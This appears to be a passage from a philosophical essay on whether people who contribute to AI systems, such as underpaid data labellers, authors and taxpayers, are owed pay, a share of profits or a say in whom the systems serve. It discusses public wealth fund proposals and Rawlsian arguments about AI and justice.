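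Data workers earn up to $2 an hour in Kenya, while their American counterparts start at $18, according to the researcher Milagros Miceli in RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*. Lower prices in Kenya hardly account for a ninefold difference. The same label improves a model equally and takes about as much of a person's time wherever it is made, so neither the benefit to the company nor the worker's sacrifice explains the gap. Kenyan workers probably earn less because they have fewer alternatives, and Otsuka's example of the hungry surfers suggests that a lack of alternatives doesn't make a wage fair.

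Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, puts some of the blame on governments. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she compares educated workers like herself to a cake, and says poorer countries are giving it away without fighting for the workers' rights. But a country that asks for more may lose the work. When Meta ended its contract with a company in Nairobi, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs.

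Reciprocity therefore gives Youssef a strong claim to better pay from the companies that profit from his work, wherever they are. It gives him a weaker claim to a share of what those companies become worth. If he were paid fairly, he would be like someone who helped build a factory, and we don't usually think that builders are owed part of the factory's profits.

### Free use and public research

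Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives up very little when the company learns from the conversation, and free use of the chatbot seems an ample return. A man whose old forum posts trained the model but who never uses it gets no such return. He may have agreed to the training, since Luo and colleagues note that Reddit and Meta require users to grant training rights in order to use their platforms. But agreeing to such terms in order to talk to friends is poor evidence that the exchange is fair.

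OpenAI argued in a 2026 policy paper, The Decoder reports, that access to AI should be treated as fundamental to taking part in the economy, on a par with literacy or electricity. This makes it harder to count free use of AI as payment to the people whose work went into it, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If people have a claim to something because they need it, giving it to them doesn't settle a separate debt, just as a school can't count reading lessons as pupils' pay for sweeping the yard.

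Taxpayers look more like Hart's cooperators than the recipe seeker, because they followed rules and bore a burden. But they paid for research that scientists would publish for anyone to use, including a company that builds on it. If they have a claim, it is probably the same one they have against the engineer, a claim to a fair division of what people earn under the laws they all sustain.

### A dividend for every American

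A public fund could avoid having to trace contributions by paying everyone the same. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US Senator Bernie Sanders argues for such a fund on the ground that AI is built on books, songs, computer code and conversations that companies mostly took without permission or payment. The bill he introduced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

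Sanders writes that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity." The checks, however, would go only to people in America, and would total $350 billion a year. Shared among everyone in the world, that would be a little over $40 each a year, roughly 70 percent of what an Egyptian data worker makes on the platforms in an average month. MoveOn's petition for the bill, *Tell Congress* (2026), avoids this mismatch by crediting the labor and data to "everyday Americans", but that leaves out Youssef and Adaeze.

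Sanders also compares the fund with Norway's, which invests the country's oil wealth. The comparison doesn't support an argument from contribution, because no Norwegian made the oil. Norwegians share the money because the oil belonged to Norway, and humanity's knowledge doesn't belong to the United States.

Sangiovanni's theory suggests a better argument for an American dividend, though he hasn't made it. AI companies owe much of their value to American courts, markets and property law, which people in America sustain together, so those people have a claim to a fair division of the gain. This explains why the dividend could be limited to people in America. But the argument applies just as well to companies that make valves, and it would hold even if AI systems had learned nothing from anyone's books.

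Other supporters of public funds don't rely on contribution. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund as a response to the prospect that wealth will go mostly to the machines' owners as human labor loses its value. This is a reason to help people who lose their incomes, whether or not any model was trained on their work. That reason applies to Jonas, who has written nothing, but it also applies to a translator in Lagos, even though OpenAI's fund would give a stake only to citizens.

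The proposals also differ greatly in size. Munis (2026) reports in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he couldn't support 50 percent. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a report that Altman has suggested 5 percent. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want insurance against regulation and their own struggle to make a profit.

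Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69 percent supported a 50 percent transfer. No one has been paid yet, and payments might be slow even if a bill passed, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, according to Munis. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some public pension plans to gain from the AI boom long before any of these proposals takes effect. Their members would profit as investors, regardless of what they had contributed to a model.

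### AI and the basic structure

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues that AI is now part of society's basic structure, to which Rawls confined his principles of justice. Algorithms help determine who gets bail, welfare and loans. Gabriel gives two reasons why principles of distributive justice apply to such systems.

Gabriel gives two reasons for applying principles of justice to AI systems. The first is what Rawls called background justice. Even if each deal between individuals looks fair, many deals together can leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever the rich offer. Institutions are supposed to prevent this, and AI systems increasingly affect whether they do. The second is that these systems profoundly affect people's chances in life. Gabriel's examples are mostly scoring and prediction tools, and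 his case is presumably stronger now that AI agents do much more of the economy's work.

If Gabriel is right, Rawls's difference principle applies to AI, and a system that forms part of a major institution should make the worst-off people at least as well off as any alternative design would. He adds that taxing the winners afterward isn't enough, because some inequalities are easier to prevent than to repair. For example, a yearly payment wouldn't restore the self-respect of a woman whom a welfare agency's software had wrongly flagged for fraud.

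Under this argument, egalitarian obligations hold among the people whose lives the institutions govern, not among those who built the software. Gabriel doesn't discuss data workers, but the implication seems clear. If a program decides how many hours of care Jonas gets, its designers must consider him, even though he contributed nothing to it. Youssef has no such claim on an American bank's lending model, even if he labeled the data for it. He would have one in Egypt if Egyptian banks used the model. The American company would then have what Gabriel calls "duties of deployment", to support just institutions and not subvert them.

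Youssef might eventually be owed more under Sangiovanni's theory, because Bost noted that it could come to apply to organizations other than states. Suppose people came to need AI systems as much as they need courts, and companies provided these systems worldwide with the help of workers in Cairo and Nairobi. Those workers would then help to provide a basic collective good for people in other countries, which Sangiovanni thinks hardly happens now. But no AI company yet protects people's homes or enforces their contracts. Even if one did, Youssef would be owed more only if buying labels from him counted as cooperating with him.

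### Whom an AI system should serve

Researchers who try to give AI systems the right goals also have to decide whose goals those should be. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever the effect on others, from social alignment, in which it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that there must at least be limits on what users can get a system to do to other people. Neither paper bases its answer on who contributed to the system.

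If contribution did decide whom the system must serve, the owners would have a good claim, since they paid for the computers and the engineers, but not an exclusive one. Citizens of the United States, and of any other country that funded the research, could point to their taxes and courts. Adaeze and Youssef could point to the novel and the labels. The system would have to serve an enormous number of people in many countries, though not everyone.

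If a chatbot owed people help in return for the work it learned from, it would have to serve them unequally. Suppose a farmer in Niger who has never been online borrows a phone and asks a chatbot about her sick child, and a prolific blogger in Boston asks the same question about his. It would be absurd for the chatbot to take more care over the blogger's child because it had learned from his posts.

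Contributing work to an AI system seems to give people a claim on what it earns, but not on whom it serves. The masons who built a hospital should be paid properly, but they don't get to decide which patients the doctors see. An owner's control over a system is also limited. If an engineer tells her AI agent to hide a defect in a valve from a buyer in Cairo, the agent should refuse, whether or not the buyer has ever labeled images for AI training.
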